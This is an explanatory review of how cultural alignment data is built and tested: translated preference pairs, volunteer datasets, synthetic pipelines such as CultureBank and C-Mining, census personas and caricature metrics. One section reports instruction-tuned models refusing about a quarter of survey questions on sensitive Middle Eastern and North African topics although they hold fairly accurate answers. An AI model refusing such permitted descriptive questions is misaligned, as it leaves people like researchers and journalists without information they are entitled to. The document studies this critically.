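A test of everyday local knowledge, with questions such as what a common school cafeteria food is in Algeria, gives some idea of what is missing. Tiny Aya correctly answered 11 percent of the questions about northern Nigeria in Hausa and 24 percent in English. For Ethiopia, it got 12 percent right in Amharic and 31 percent in English. Part of the gap may come from poor reading or writing in Hausa and Amharic, but the model clearly has some local knowledge that it can't use when asked in the local language. The most direct remedy would be for volunteers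 to write examples about Nigerian life in Hausa, though Salamanca and colleagues did not test this.

The volunteers also contributed material that translated English data would probably lack. The Telugu group added as many *sathakams* as they could find. Telugu schoolchildren study this form of poetry, and chatbots handle it badly. Chen and colleagues' comparison of native and translated data is consistent with this.

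However, volunteers can't supply most of the data. A year of organising produced only 79 examples in Kurdish, while a translation system can produce thousands in a day. Volunteers' writing is more useful where models have no examples to copy, and as test questions. The Aya volunteers' examples already serve as a test set of 250 prompts in each of seven languages, including Telugu and Yoruba.

People outside the core team played a much smaller part in Tiny Aya. Salamanca and colleagues thank 47 people, including several who co-wrote *Aya Dataset*, for reviewing lists of stopwords (very common words like "the" and "of"). The lab used such lists to filter the pretraining text.

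## Which norms travel with translated English data?

Translating a preference pair changes the language of both answers but keeps the choice that a person or a model made between them, so even a perfect translation teaches a model to prefer what the original annotators preferred.

### A pair about an elderly parent

In an invented example, an English dataset contains the question "My mother is 78 and can't live alone any more. I've been offered a good job in another city. What should I do?" Answer A says that the decision is the user's, that guilt is a poor reason to turn down a career, and that they can look for paid care. Answer B suggests talking to the whole family first, asking whether the mother would move too, and finding out whether the job can wait. Both answers are sensible. The annotators live in the United States, and most of them choose A.

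A developer then translates the pair into Vietnamese. Vietnamese readers may rank the answers differently, though plenty of them would choose A and plenty of Americans would choose B. Suppose that 80 of 100 American annotators prefer A and that the dataset keeps every vote. If $z$ stands for $\beta[\log \rho(A) - \log \rho(B)]$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.8 \log \sigma(z) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-z)$$

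which is lowest when $\sigma(z) = 0.8$. Training therefore pulls the model towards an 80 percent preference for A in Vietnamese as well. If only 35 of 100 Vietnamese readers preferred A, their votes would pull it towards 35 percent. A better translator can't close that gap, because the translator never touches the votes. Many datasets keep only one label per pair, which makes the gap wider, since 80 percent becomes 100 and training pushes $\sigma(z)$ towards 1. A real dataset might include this question only once, but the same annotators will have judged its other questions about family, work and duty.

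Preference training depends on the differences between two answers, so clumsy phrasing that both share roughly cancels out, but a norm that distinguishes them does not.

Norms can also travel without translated answers. In CROCO, the models wrote their own answers, and a reward model trained only on English preferences chose between them. If that reward model favours answers like A, the Danish data will contain the same preference.

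### Early tests of Western bias

Researchers first looked for this problem in model outputs rather than training data. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous and colleagues (2024) had models fill in blanks in Arabic sentences about subjects such as food, drink, clothing and religion. The models, including those built for Arabic, tended to favour Western items even where the sentence called for an Arab one. Other researchers gave models questions from international opinion surveys. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) summarise these studies as consistently finding that models favour answers associated with Western culture, even when the prompt is in another language and after preference training.

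These tests show a bias but not its source. Pretraining text also over-represents Western countries, so a model could have a Western bias before it is trained on any alignment data.

### Moral judgments in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's moral judgments depend on the language of the question. They tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of their four datasets have English questions and labels: MoralExceptQA, with 148 cases of possibly justified rule-breaking, and the much larger ETHICS. A third, CMoralEval, has Chinese questions and labels. The researchers machine-translated these three into the other languages. They used 194 dilemmas per language from the fourth, UniMoral, which needs no translation because speakers of each language supplied the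 dilemmas and the judgments.

The same model often judged the same case differently when the language changed. In one example, a person stopped exercising with their trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. A model accepted this as a fair excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic. On the English datasets, the models' verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish 18 percent of the time and from those in Chinese 21 percent.

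The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model's verdicts match the human labels. English scored highest on the English datasets, as expected, and also on UniMoral, where it reached 0.75. Spanish and Chinese came next at 0.63 and 0.62, followed by Russian at 0.57 and Arabic at 0.47, and Hindi was last at 0.32. On the Chinese dataset, Russian came first with 0.51 and English scored higher than Chinese, although the paper's summary of its results puts English first there too. The order on that dataset probably means little, because the questions have two possible answers and a coin flip would score about 0.5 if the labels are evenly split.

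The low scores have a simpler explanation than models judging by English-speaking norms in every language. A model that always gives the same verdict gets an average F1 of 0.33 when the labels are evenly split (2/3 for that verdict and 0 for the other), which is about the Hindi score on UniMoral. On MoralExceptQA, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 0.78 in English and 0.11 in Hindi, far worse than guessing, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.70 and 0.72. Imported values would hardly make a model wrong on nine out of ten yes-or-no questions. Missing or unreadable answers could lower the score that much, and Farid and colleagues mention one Hindi reply from which they couldn't extract a verdict. The UniMoral dilemmas also differ between languages, so some sets may be harder.

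Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons Qwen 3.5 (27 billion parameters) gave for its verdicts, using a judge model to classify them. Reasoning about consequences (utilitarianism) was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was most common. They interpreted this as a Western-leaning style of reasoning that the languages share. But many of their prompts named a moral theory to apply, and one Hindi prompt described the model as an expert in utilitarianism, so the prompts probably account for part of the similarity.

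A sharper test of imported norms would compare a model's Hindi verdicts with those of Americans and Indians on the same dilemma. The study also can't show whether alignment data is responsible for the differences, since it compares finished models without varying their training data. Farid and colleagues treat the differences as patterns in model behaviour and say that none of their datasets fully represents the morality of a community.

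### Refusals about the Middle East and North Africa

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, compared 26 models with survey answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They used 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, with 1.53 million human responses. Their score for one question in one country is

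$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - \bar{y}|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $\bar{y}$ is the average human answer, and $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the ends of the answer scale. If people average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2.5, the score is 0.7.

Zahraei and colleagues selected 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of these and 12.4 percent of harmless questions, such as those about the importance of family. For each refusal, the researchers also examined the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers just before it refused. On the 29 questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. They call this the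 alignment veto, meaning that the model represents local opinion fairly accurately but safety training blocks it.

Results from successive stages of training fit this account. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 refused 9.3 percent of the sensitive questions after SFT, 18.6 percent after DPO and 35.7 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The score of the answers it gave rose from 0.599 to 0.670 after DPO and then stayed level. Researchers also switched refusals on and off in two models by changing their activations during generation.

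The effect is narrow, though. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the hidden answers had no advantage on average. The refusal counts are also too high. Three people checked 500 replies that a judge model had marked as refusals and found a real answer in 27.2 percent. Correcting for this reduced the extra refusals on sensitive questions from 7.3 to 6.2 points, averaged over all 26 models.

Refusals explain only some of the errors. On nine of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily, but their answers were far from the survey averages. Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training data from the region would change these answers. These answers are the most likely cases of imported norms in the study, though the norms could have come from pretraining as easily as from preference data.

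Asking in the local language (Arabic, Persian or Turkish) instead of English lowered the score by 0.050 on average, and nearly all the models did worse, including those built for Arabic. Zahraei and colleagues decline to name a cause because most of the models are generally weaker in these languages, so their data can't separate poor cultural understanding from poor language skills.

The drop also varied by language. The researchers asked models either to answer as a person from the country or to say how an average person there would answer. The drop in Arabic was 0.016 with the first wording and 0.033 with the second, compared with 0.036 and 0.092 in Persian and 0.054 and 0.076 in Turkish. The average drop of 0.050 is close to the plain average of these six numbers, which gives Persian and Turkish, with one country each, as much weight as Arabic, with 14. For most countries in the study,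 the drop was smaller than 0.050.

Guo and colleagues found the opposite in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, where models answered questions about local culture better in the local language than in English. The two studies measure different things. Arabic text may record facts such as what guests bring to a wedding in Cairo, while the average Egyptian answer on a four-point scale often appears in survey reports published in English.

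### How much of the data is about culture at all

Models can only learn local norms from alignment data that covers them. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used Command A to label 5.6 million examples from ten datasets by whether they have cultural content, such as local facts, customs, preferences or stereotypes. The table shows the share with cultural content.

| Dataset | Use | Cultural content (%) |
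| --- | --- | --- |
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | SFT for reasoning | 0.8 |
| Aya Dataset (new examples only) | SFT | 68.0 |
| PRISM | Preference training | 50.3 |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in the share of examples with cultural content from pretraining onwards, but the share is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci Instruct. Much of the large drop after pretraining comes from subject matter. Mathematics makes up 42 percent of the Dolci sample, and only 3.4 percent of the mathematics examples have any cultural content. Aya and PRISM, the two datasets with high shares after pretraining, are both small and came from people in many countries. Adding languages to a dataset brings in more places, but Sahu and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen when the new languages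 come from translation alone.

The drop is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The researchers labelled whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the later data, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line question. The labels are also uncertain, since human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural.

Labelling only prompts can also miss norms that appear in the answers. The question about the elderly mother mentions no country, custom or food, so a labeller could easily mark it as having no cultural content, although answer A expresses a particular view of what children owe their parents. A dataset with a low share of cultural prompts could therefore still carry many norms into translation. Questions that look neutral may carry more of them, because nobody thinks to check.

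Sahu and colleagues then tried to make better use of the existing cultural examples. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into the 66 other languages a Tiny Aya model supports, producing 3.1 million examples. In the first experiment, they trained the finished Tiny Aya model further on only the 15 percent of examples that were cultural. Accuracy on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, rose by 0.2 points. It fell by 0.8 on BLEnD, a test of everyday local knowledge, and by 5.0 on school mathematics.

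In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Tiny Aya model on all 3.1 million examples and added markers between each prompt and its answer. These are short tags that give the example's type of cultural content, place, subject, task and language. They removed some markers at random so that the model would learn to supply them itself. Compared with training on the same data without markers, this raised accuracy by 8.0 points on NormAd (from 65.4) and by 6.0 on BBQ, a test of stereotypes. Accuracy in mathematics didn't change.

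This is a promising result for a simple change. A model that sees tipping advice tagged "Japan" may learn that the advice applies to Japan and not to restaurants everywhere. But the markers also gave the subject, task and language, and Sahu and colleagues report no run with the cultural tags alone, so the gain may not come from those tags. BLEnD scores fell by 1.0 point in this experiment as well. Tags can help a model sort the norms in its data, but they can't add local knowledge that the English prompts didn't cover.

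### Collecting the choices again

If the preference labels in English data don't carry over in translation, the direct remedy is to ask local people for new ones. Guo and colleagues did this for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, gathering 3,490 questions, having nine models answer each, and asking native speakers to rate how culturally appropriate the answers were. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question became a preference pair. After DPO on these pairs, the average score of Gemma 2 9B rose from 6.49 to 6.89 out of 10 on Chinese questions, from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arab ones and from 5.09 to 5.28 on Japanese ones. Models that started out weak gained less. For example, Mistral 7B went from 2.34 to 2.35 on the Japanese questions.

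This data also beat general preference sets that were 3 to 17 times larger, some of which were machine-translated from English data such as UltraFeedback. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation, because the general sets cover truthfulness and helpfulness while the new one covers culture. A model trained on questions about local customs should do better on a test of local customs, whoever wrote the labels.

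A cleaner design keeps the same questions and collects new choices from people in each country. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. People in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India then chose the best of four answers. Developers can use such data to check, for each question, whether people in other countries prefer the answer Americans chose.

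### Should some norms carry over everywhere?

Some norms should carry over in translation. If a man asks how to hit his wife without leaving marks, a model should refuse in every language, and its developer has no reason to poll each country about it. A method that always deferred to local majorities would also fail the people those majorities treat badly.

This affects how to read Zahraei and colleagues' scores, which reward agreement with average opinion on gender equality and domestic violence. A model loses points for giving a more egalitarian answer than the average respondent, even though some developers would want that answer. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should express the average opinion, but they object that developers decide this by default, without asking anyone in the region.

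Part of the conflict disappears if a model can describe an opinion without adopting it. Asking the model how an average person from the country would answer, instead of asking it to be that person, lowered refusals on the sensitive questions from 24.1 to 17.6 percent in English and made the answers more accurate. A journalist who asks what most Jordanians think about divorce needs that description, and refusing protects nobody. Advice is harder, because the model has to recommend something to the person with the job offer and the elderly mother. Neither answer harms anyone, so that question is a much better candidate for local labels than the refusal about the violent husband.

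Local labels have their own biases. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated the answers for Guo and colleagues, and students living abroad wrote the new questions on customs. Checks by further annotators showed high agreement, but only one of these annotators was Arab. Two Arab annotators can't represent the whole Arab world, where the surveys that Zahraei and colleagues used show differences between countries.

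Preferences also differ widely within countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that participants in all five countries it studied varied substantially in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values. A single Vietnamese label on the question about the elderly mother would replace the American majority's answer with the Vietnamese majority's, but would still leave out the preference of the 35 percent who chose the other answer.

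## How is training data generated for a particular culture?

Asking local people to choose between answers gives a model local preferences, but it is slow and only covers questions that have already been written. A model can instead write questions and answers about one culture from facts that the developer supplies. Most projects that do this collect statements about the culture, select some as seeds, and attach each seed to a scenario or a persona (a short description of an imagined person). They then prompt a model to write an example from this material, filter out bad examples, and fine-tune a model on the rest.

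### One custom, from comment to training example

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank*, a structured knowledge base of what different cultural groups do, from TikTok comments. They gathered 720,000 English comments from posts tagged "cultural difference" or "culture shock" and trained a small classifier to pick out the ones about culture. Llama 2 then sorted each of these comments into fields such as the cultural group, the setting, the people involved and their behaviour. For example, "Japanese do not tip service staff" and "In Japan, people do not give tips" become two records.

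An algorithm groups similar records, the pipeline drops any group of fewer than five, and another model summarises each remaining group as one descriptor. Each descriptor has an agreement level. For example, if nine out of ten commenters agreed that diners in Japan don't tip, the level would be 0.9.

Next, a model writes a scenario, a client and a question for each descriptor. The question for the tipping descriptor is about which gesture expresses thanks in Japan. It doesn't mention tips, so a model answering it has to bring up the custom unprompted.

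Suppose a Canadian on her first trip to Kyoto asks how to thank the staff of a small restaurant. With the descriptor in its prompt, a teacher model might write that she should say *gochisōsama deshita* as she leaves, and that she shouldn't leave money on the table because someone may run after her to return it. The training example contains her question and this answer, but normally not the descriptor, because the student has to learn the custom rather than read it in the prompt. To make a preference pair, the developer could add a worse answer, written without the descriptor, that suggests leaving a 15 percent tip.

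Errors can enter at every step. The classifier was right 79 percent of the time, Llama 2 filled in the fields correctly 82 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the generated questions matched their descriptor. Annotators could trace 93.3 percent of a sample of 200 descriptors to related information online. Shi and colleagues checked for related information rather than accuracy because self-reported customs are hard to verify, but popular myths would also pass this check.

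The choice of comments is a bigger limitation. People who post about culture shock describe what surprised them, often as visitors, and the pipeline used only English comments. The knowledge base therefore probably covers what foreigners notice in Japan better than what people there take for granted.

### Seeds from surveys

Surveys record people's own views rather than a visitor's. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) starts with 50 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether a main goal in life has been to make one's parents proud. GPT-4 paraphrased each question, and a filter kept only paraphrases whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original's (1 means that they point the same way). GPT-4 then replaced some words with synonyms. With five templates per question and two versions of each, 50 questions become 500, and each paraphrase keeps the culture's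 answer to the original question.

The filter let through some bad paraphrases. One of the paper's examples asks whether bringing "vanity" to one's parents has been a central life goal, so the model would learn to answer a question about vanity with an answer about pride. Most paraphrases were better, since 50 readers gave a sample an average of 4.60 out of 5 for keeping the meaning.

Each culture gets a single answer to each question. Li and colleagues use languages to represent cultures, so the "Arabic" answer averages responses from Jordan and Iraq, and the "Spanish" answer averages responses from Mexico and Argentina. If half the respondents chose 1 (strongly agree) and half chose 4 (strongly disagree), the average would be 2.5, even though every respondent held a strong view.

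*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training only on the World Values Survey can make a model's representations of different cultures more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia text, and especially short scenarios about social norms, made the adapted models more distinct, but trade-offs remained between distinctiveness, knowledge and performance.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the English questions and answers for about $6 per model. The tuned models beat the original by 8.1 percent on average across 59 tests in nine languages. Nearly all the tests involve classifying text, for example as hate speech or spam, which has little to do with training topics such as pride in one's parents. In the paper's sample outputs, GPT-3.5 often declined to judge a sentence without more context, while the tuned model gave a clear answer. Some of the gain may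 therefore come from learning to commit to an answer.

### Seeds from web searches

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, argue that data about broad values doesn't transfer well to specific tasks. Their pipeline, CultureManager, instead gives GPT-4o the name of a culture, the name of a task, such as detecting gender bias, and a few unlabelled examples of the task. GPT-4o writes search queries, a search agent retrieves and summarises web pages, and GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the task's format.

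One search query was about how German cultural values influence the workplace. The resulting example pairs a question about how important rules are in German corporate culture with the answer that people follow them strictly, and this answer is labelled "true". Searches for a country's "cultural values" probably return many pages of generalisations like this one, which is one way generated data can drift towards stereotypes.

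CultureManager trains a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each culture, so that the same weights aren't trained on conflicting Turkish and Chinese answers to the same question. The base model predicts which culture a user's text belongs to and switches on the matching adapter. Its predictions were correct more than 95 percent of the time on most tasks.

The gains are large, but some of the baselines are weak. On two tests of detecting hateful and offensive Arabic text, the average F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.97 to 57.18 after training. A long prompt telling the untrained model to take the perspective of a person from the culture reached 56.34. On German questions from CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 30.30 to 62.91, while training on CultureLLM's survey data reached 59.20. Qwen's starting score is poor. If F1 counts only the "true"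 items as positives, a model that always answered "true" would score about 43, because 35 of the 128 German items are true.

Nobody checked the generated examples by hand. Zhang and colleagues rely on GPT-4o's alignment to guarantee that the retrieved content is trustworthy, but alignment doesn't ensure that facts about Korean families are accurate. They checked that no test item appeared word for word in the training data, which would not catch reworded test questions.

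### C-Mining: finding seeds by geometry

In the projects above, a person or a model decides what counts as cultural. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the geometry of an embedding space, where a model represents texts as vectors and texts with similar meanings lie close together regardless of language. A German article on mathematics lies near its Chinese counterpart. The Chinese term *jianghu*, which refers to a social and moral order associated with ancient China, has no close equivalent elsewhere, so an article about it has mostly other Chinese articles as neighbours. C-Mining looks for clusters like this, made up mostly of texts in one language.

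The first stage works within one language at a time. Zeng and colleagues took a million Wikipedia articles each in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Spanish, and three million in English. They removed entries such as dates and measurements, converted the title and first paragraph of each remaining article into a vector $e$, and sorted the vectors into thematic clusters. For each article $m$, they calculated the average distance to its five nearest neighbours $\mathcal{N}(m)$:

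$$\delta_m = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(m)} \lVert e_m - e_j \rVert$$

They kept articles for which this distance was below the cluster's median, which removes outliers. A second score favours coherent articles over lists of unrelated facts. It compares every paragraph of an article with every other, and turns the similarities for paragraph $i$ into shares $P_{i1}, \dots, P_{in}$ that add up to 1:

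$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}\Big)$$

$H$ is highest when each paragraph is equally related to all the others. The score also favours long articles, because its maximum for an article with $n$ paragraphs is $\log n$, which is 0.69 for two paragraphs and 3.00 for twenty.

The second stage pools the surviving articles from all six languages and clusters them again. It keeps a cluster $G$ if it has at least five articles and one language $l$ makes up more than 80 percent of it:

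$$\gamma(G, l) = \frac{\text{articles in } G \text{ written in } l}{\text{all articles in } G} > 0.8$$

A cluster of 17 Chinese and 3 Japanese articles passes because 85 percent of its articles are Chinese, while a cluster of 15 and 5 fails at 75 percent. The titles and first paragraphs of articles in the passing clusters are used as seeds for questions. Qwen3 235B receives several central seeds from one cluster at a time and writes multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer questions. The model is instructed to include tempting stereotypes among the wrong options.

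This rule finds subjects covered almost entirely in one language, which is not quite the same as finding subjects specific to one culture. A tradition described in both Chinese and Japanese articles could end up in a mixed cluster and be dropped. The rule also treats French articles about Dakar and Paris alike because they share a language. Language experts rated the seeds as more culturally specific than those from an earlier method, but their scoring guide gives higher scores to terms exclusive to one nation, so it also favors subjects that are not shared.

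The search costs about $11 per million entries, compared with an estimated $1,750 for having a commercial model extract seeds. But all six languages have very large Wikipedias. In a language with few articles, the neighbourhoods would be sparse and the islands harder to find.

### How well C-Mining's data works

Zeng and colleagues generated 50,000 question-and-answer pairs and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on them. They also trained the same model on data from the earlier projects. The table gives the scores on four tests of cultural knowledge and norms.

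| Training data | CulturalBench-Hard | BLEnD | SAGE | CultureScope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.75 | 77.12 | 93.19 | 80.64 |
| CultureLLM | 38.99 | 74.75 | 90.02 | 77.75 |
| CultureBank | 40.13 | 77.75 | 96.23 | 82.56 |
| C-Mining | 40.78 | 80.94 | 96.59 | 82.65 |

C-Mining's headline result is a gain of 6.03 points on CulturalBench-Hard. CultureBank's data produced a gain only 0.65 points smaller, a difference of about eight of the 1,228 questions. C-Mining's clearest lead is on BLEnD. The paper gives that gain as 3.13 points in both its text and a caption, but the scores it reports, 77.12 and 80.94, differ by 3.82 points, which is the correct gain unless the scores themselves are wrong.

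To test whether the seeds matter, Zeng and colleagues ran the same generation process with other seeds and trained Qwen3 32B on the results. On CulturalBench-Hard, the model scored 44.62 without training, 43.31 with random Wikipedia seeds, 44.83 with seeds from the first stage alone and 46.98 with the full method. The order was the same on BLEnD. The random seeds led to the same kinds of question, so this is good evidence that practising the question formats doesn't explain the whole gain. But on SAGE, random seeds produced most of the improvement, raising the score from 95.01 to 96.84, compared with 97.57 for the full method. They didn't run this comparison on the smaller model, which had the larger gain on CulturalBench-Hard.

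### Personas drawn from a census

A persona specifies who is asking the question in an example, while the seed supplies the topic. A question about tipping in Japan could come from a student on a budget or from a hotel manager who trains foreign staff. If a developer asks a model to invent people without further instructions, the model's output determines who is in the population. Researchers often don't specify the population they want to represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of studies that use synthetic personas, found that 43 percent targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and that half mentioned no attributes such as age or sex in their main text.

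Sampling from census statistics sets the mix of people in advance. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how NVIDIA makes its Nemotron-Personas this way, using a probabilistic graphical model, which represents how attributes depend on one another. A simple version with three attributes would be

$$P(\text{age}, \text{province}, \text{job}) = P(\text{age})\,P(\text{province} \mid \text{age})\,P(\text{job} \mid \text{age}, \text{province})$$

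The program first draws an age, then a province in proportion to the census figures for that age, then a job. For South Korea, it might draw a 67-year-old oyster farmer from South Jeolla, on the south coast. A language model then expands this profile in two stages, also using a description of the person's personality.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds personas in the same two steps and reports that models role-play more consistent and distinguishable personalities when the profiles are more detailed. But the census provides only the basic facts about each persona. The model generates the farmer's hobbies, opinions and favourite dishes from its associations with 67-year-old oyster farmers, so a population with the right proportions can still consist of stereotypes.

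In April 2026, NVIDIA released a Korean set of a million synthetic persona records. Each describes a person in seven texts, covering work, sports, arts, travel, food and family, plus a summary. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) compares the set with official statistics on sex, age and province. Such a comparison can show whether the set has too few older women in South Jeolla, for example, but not whether the texts describe them believably.

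Developers use such sets to vary training data. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) samples 1,000 adult personas from the American set to generate conversations for training an assistant. It treats their attributes as background rather than as true preferences, which is sensible because a census doesn't record what people want from an assistant. In Japan, NTT DATA used the national set to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and accuracy on legal questions rose from 15.3 to 79.3 percent. The legal content probably contributed far more to this increase than the personas did.

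### Jupiter-N's British data

In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) combines personas with CultureBank to adapt Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, to British users. Each example starts from a question, a description of the person asking it and relevant descriptors of British culture. In the system prompt, Drayson instructs Qwen3 235B to act as a British assistant, take the person's background into account and use the descriptors without quoting them.

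Drayson used a version of Qwen3 that answers without first writing out its reasoning. A reasoning model would discuss the descriptors and the persona before answering, which would leak the system prompt into the training data. A student model trained on that data could learn to refer to notes about British customs that its users never gave it.

The project made only 1,410 of these examples, about 1.2 percent of the examples in its training mix. Drayson reports no test of British cultural knowledge and acknowledges that nobody evaluated the cultural data by hand, so there is no evidence on whether the data worked. The report describes CultureBank as validated by members of the groups concerned, but CultureBank's own quality check covered 200 descriptors and assessed their format, traceability and meaningfulness.

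The design may also suit visitors better than residents. Its prompt lets the answer mention the questioner's home country, and CultureBank's comments are mostly about cultural differences. An explanation of why people in Britain queue is useful to a newcomer, but someone from Leeds who wants help with a complaint to the council needs a model that knows how councils work and doesn't explain familiar customs.

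### What a higher score fails to show

Most of these evaluations test whether a model recognises a fact. CulturalBench has 1,696 questions that people wrote and checked, covering 45 regions and 17 topics such as food and etiquette. In its hard version, the model judges whether proposed answers are true or false. BLEnD uses multiple choice. Both benchmarks name the country and supply the candidate answers. C-Mining and CultureManager train models on questions in similar formats.

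A useful model has to mention a custom when it matters and leave it out when it doesn't. Someone planning a dinner in Kyoto may need to know about tipping, but won't ask whether the statement "diners in Japan leave a 20 percent tip" is false. Shi and colleagues tested models with both classification questions and consulting scenarios, like the one about thanking people in Japan, and the two kinds of test gave different results.

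In the scenarios, a judge model scored how well each answer conveyed the custom in the descriptor. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, scored 66.9 before training on CultureBank and 68.7 after SFT and DPO. On the customs with the most supporting comments, its score fell from 73.9 to 72.4. On a separate test of inferences that Americans and Indians had labelled, its score fell from 59.9 to 56.3 on the American labels and from 60.8 to 55.4 on the Indian ones. The paper's summary of these results mentions only improvements, which came from the version trained with SFT alone.

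In 50 comparisons, human judges preferred the DPO-trained Mixtral in 36 percent, the original in 15 percent, and rated the two equal in 49 percent. The judges found it hard to decide which answer was more culturally aware, partly because they didn't belong to the cultures involved.

Extra cultural detail also does not always improve a response. When asked to compare Chinese and American New Year celebrations, the model trained on C-Mining's data added the custom of cleaning the house to sweep away bad luck and the televised Spring Festival Gala, which the original left out. It also listed the Rose Parade and the Tournament of Roses as separate events, although the parade is part of the tournament.

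These tests are even less informative about the advice a model gives. A model could correctly mark as true that many adult children in Vietnam live with their ageing parents, yet tell every Vietnamese user with a job offer in another city that guilt is a poor reason to turn it down. It could also make the opposite mistake and assume, because a user is Vietnamese, that she wants to live with her mother. Neither mistake would lower its score on CulturalBench.

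## When does generated cultural data become caricature?

A model-written story set in Amritsar, in northern India, describes a meal of *rajma chawal* (beans with rice) and *sarson ka saag* (mustard greens) with flatbread. People there eat all of these dishes, but a reader who knew the region pointed out that they don't usually eat them together. The story would pass a check against a cultural knowledge base because each dish is accurate for the region.

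This is caricature, a depiction that exaggerates the traits thought typical of a group and erases the differences within it. It differs from factual error, such as the claim in another story that the desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur, which can be corrected with a map. It also differs from insult, because a caricature can be flattering. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025) studied how models retell history and found that the distortion came from tone, stance and emphasis rather than overt toxicity. Filters for false or abusive text will therefore miss much of it.

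### Scoring caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) measure caricature by whether a text reveals which group it is meant to represent and whether the group's supposed traits displace the topic. They had GPT-4 write forum posts and interview answers as 15 kinds of person. To score posts about health written as a Hispanic person, they compared them with posts about health written as "a person" and posts written as a Hispanic person with no topic given, using 100 texts of each kind.

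The first part uses a classifier trained to tell the Hispanic person's health posts from the unspecified person's. If it does no better than chance, the posts can't be a caricature. If it does better, the posts may still not be a caricature, because groups hold different opinions on some subjects.

For the second part, they found the words that distinguish the posts with only a group from the posts with only a topic, and used the words' vectors to define a direction $V$ that points from the topic towards the group. The score is

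$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{\cos(S, V) - \cos(S_{\text{topic}}, V)}{\cos(S_{\text{group}}, V) - \cos(S_{\text{topic}}, V)}$$

where $S$ stands for the posts being scored, $S_{\text{topic}}$ and $S_{\text{group}}$ for the two comparison sets, and cos for the average cosine similarity. If the comparison sets have similarities of −0.1 and 0.3 and the scored posts have 0.2, the score is 0.75. At 0 the posts read like anybody's posts about health, and at 1 they read like posts about being Hispanic.

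The classifier could identify every group, with over 95 percent accuracy in the interviews, so only the exaggeration score was useful for ranking them. In the forum posts, the score was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health. When GPT-4 wrote about computers as a nonbinary person, the posts were mostly about identity.

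The score doesn't detect every stereotype. Given no topic, GPT-4's "woman" praised her new vacuum cleaner, yet women had some of the lowest scores.

### What Indian readers objected to

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses readers' judgments instead of a formula. In three focus groups of three people and 15 individual surveys, participants read English stories that GPT-4 had set in their own regions. Their objections fell into seven categories: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, linguistic errors and logical errors.

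Clichés and oversimplifications come closest to caricature. In one story set in Kerala, a school had its own Kathakali group, but the reader considered the dance form too specialised for that. Another story called the floor art at a Kolkata wedding *rangoli*, a name known all over India, instead of the local word, *alpana*. One participant said, "I would say the writer is not from India."

Bhagat and colleagues had six models write 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages, and recruited 108 annotators from 71 regions to mark the faults. The annotators marked 2,925 passages, about 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88 percent of the stories. The faults include spelling mistakes and plot holes, so the 88 percent figure doesn't measure how often the stories were caricatures. Each annotator read five stories that no one else read, so agreement between annotators can't be measured.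 Some prompts also invited clichés, such as one about a tourist who learns a family's unfamiliar traditions.

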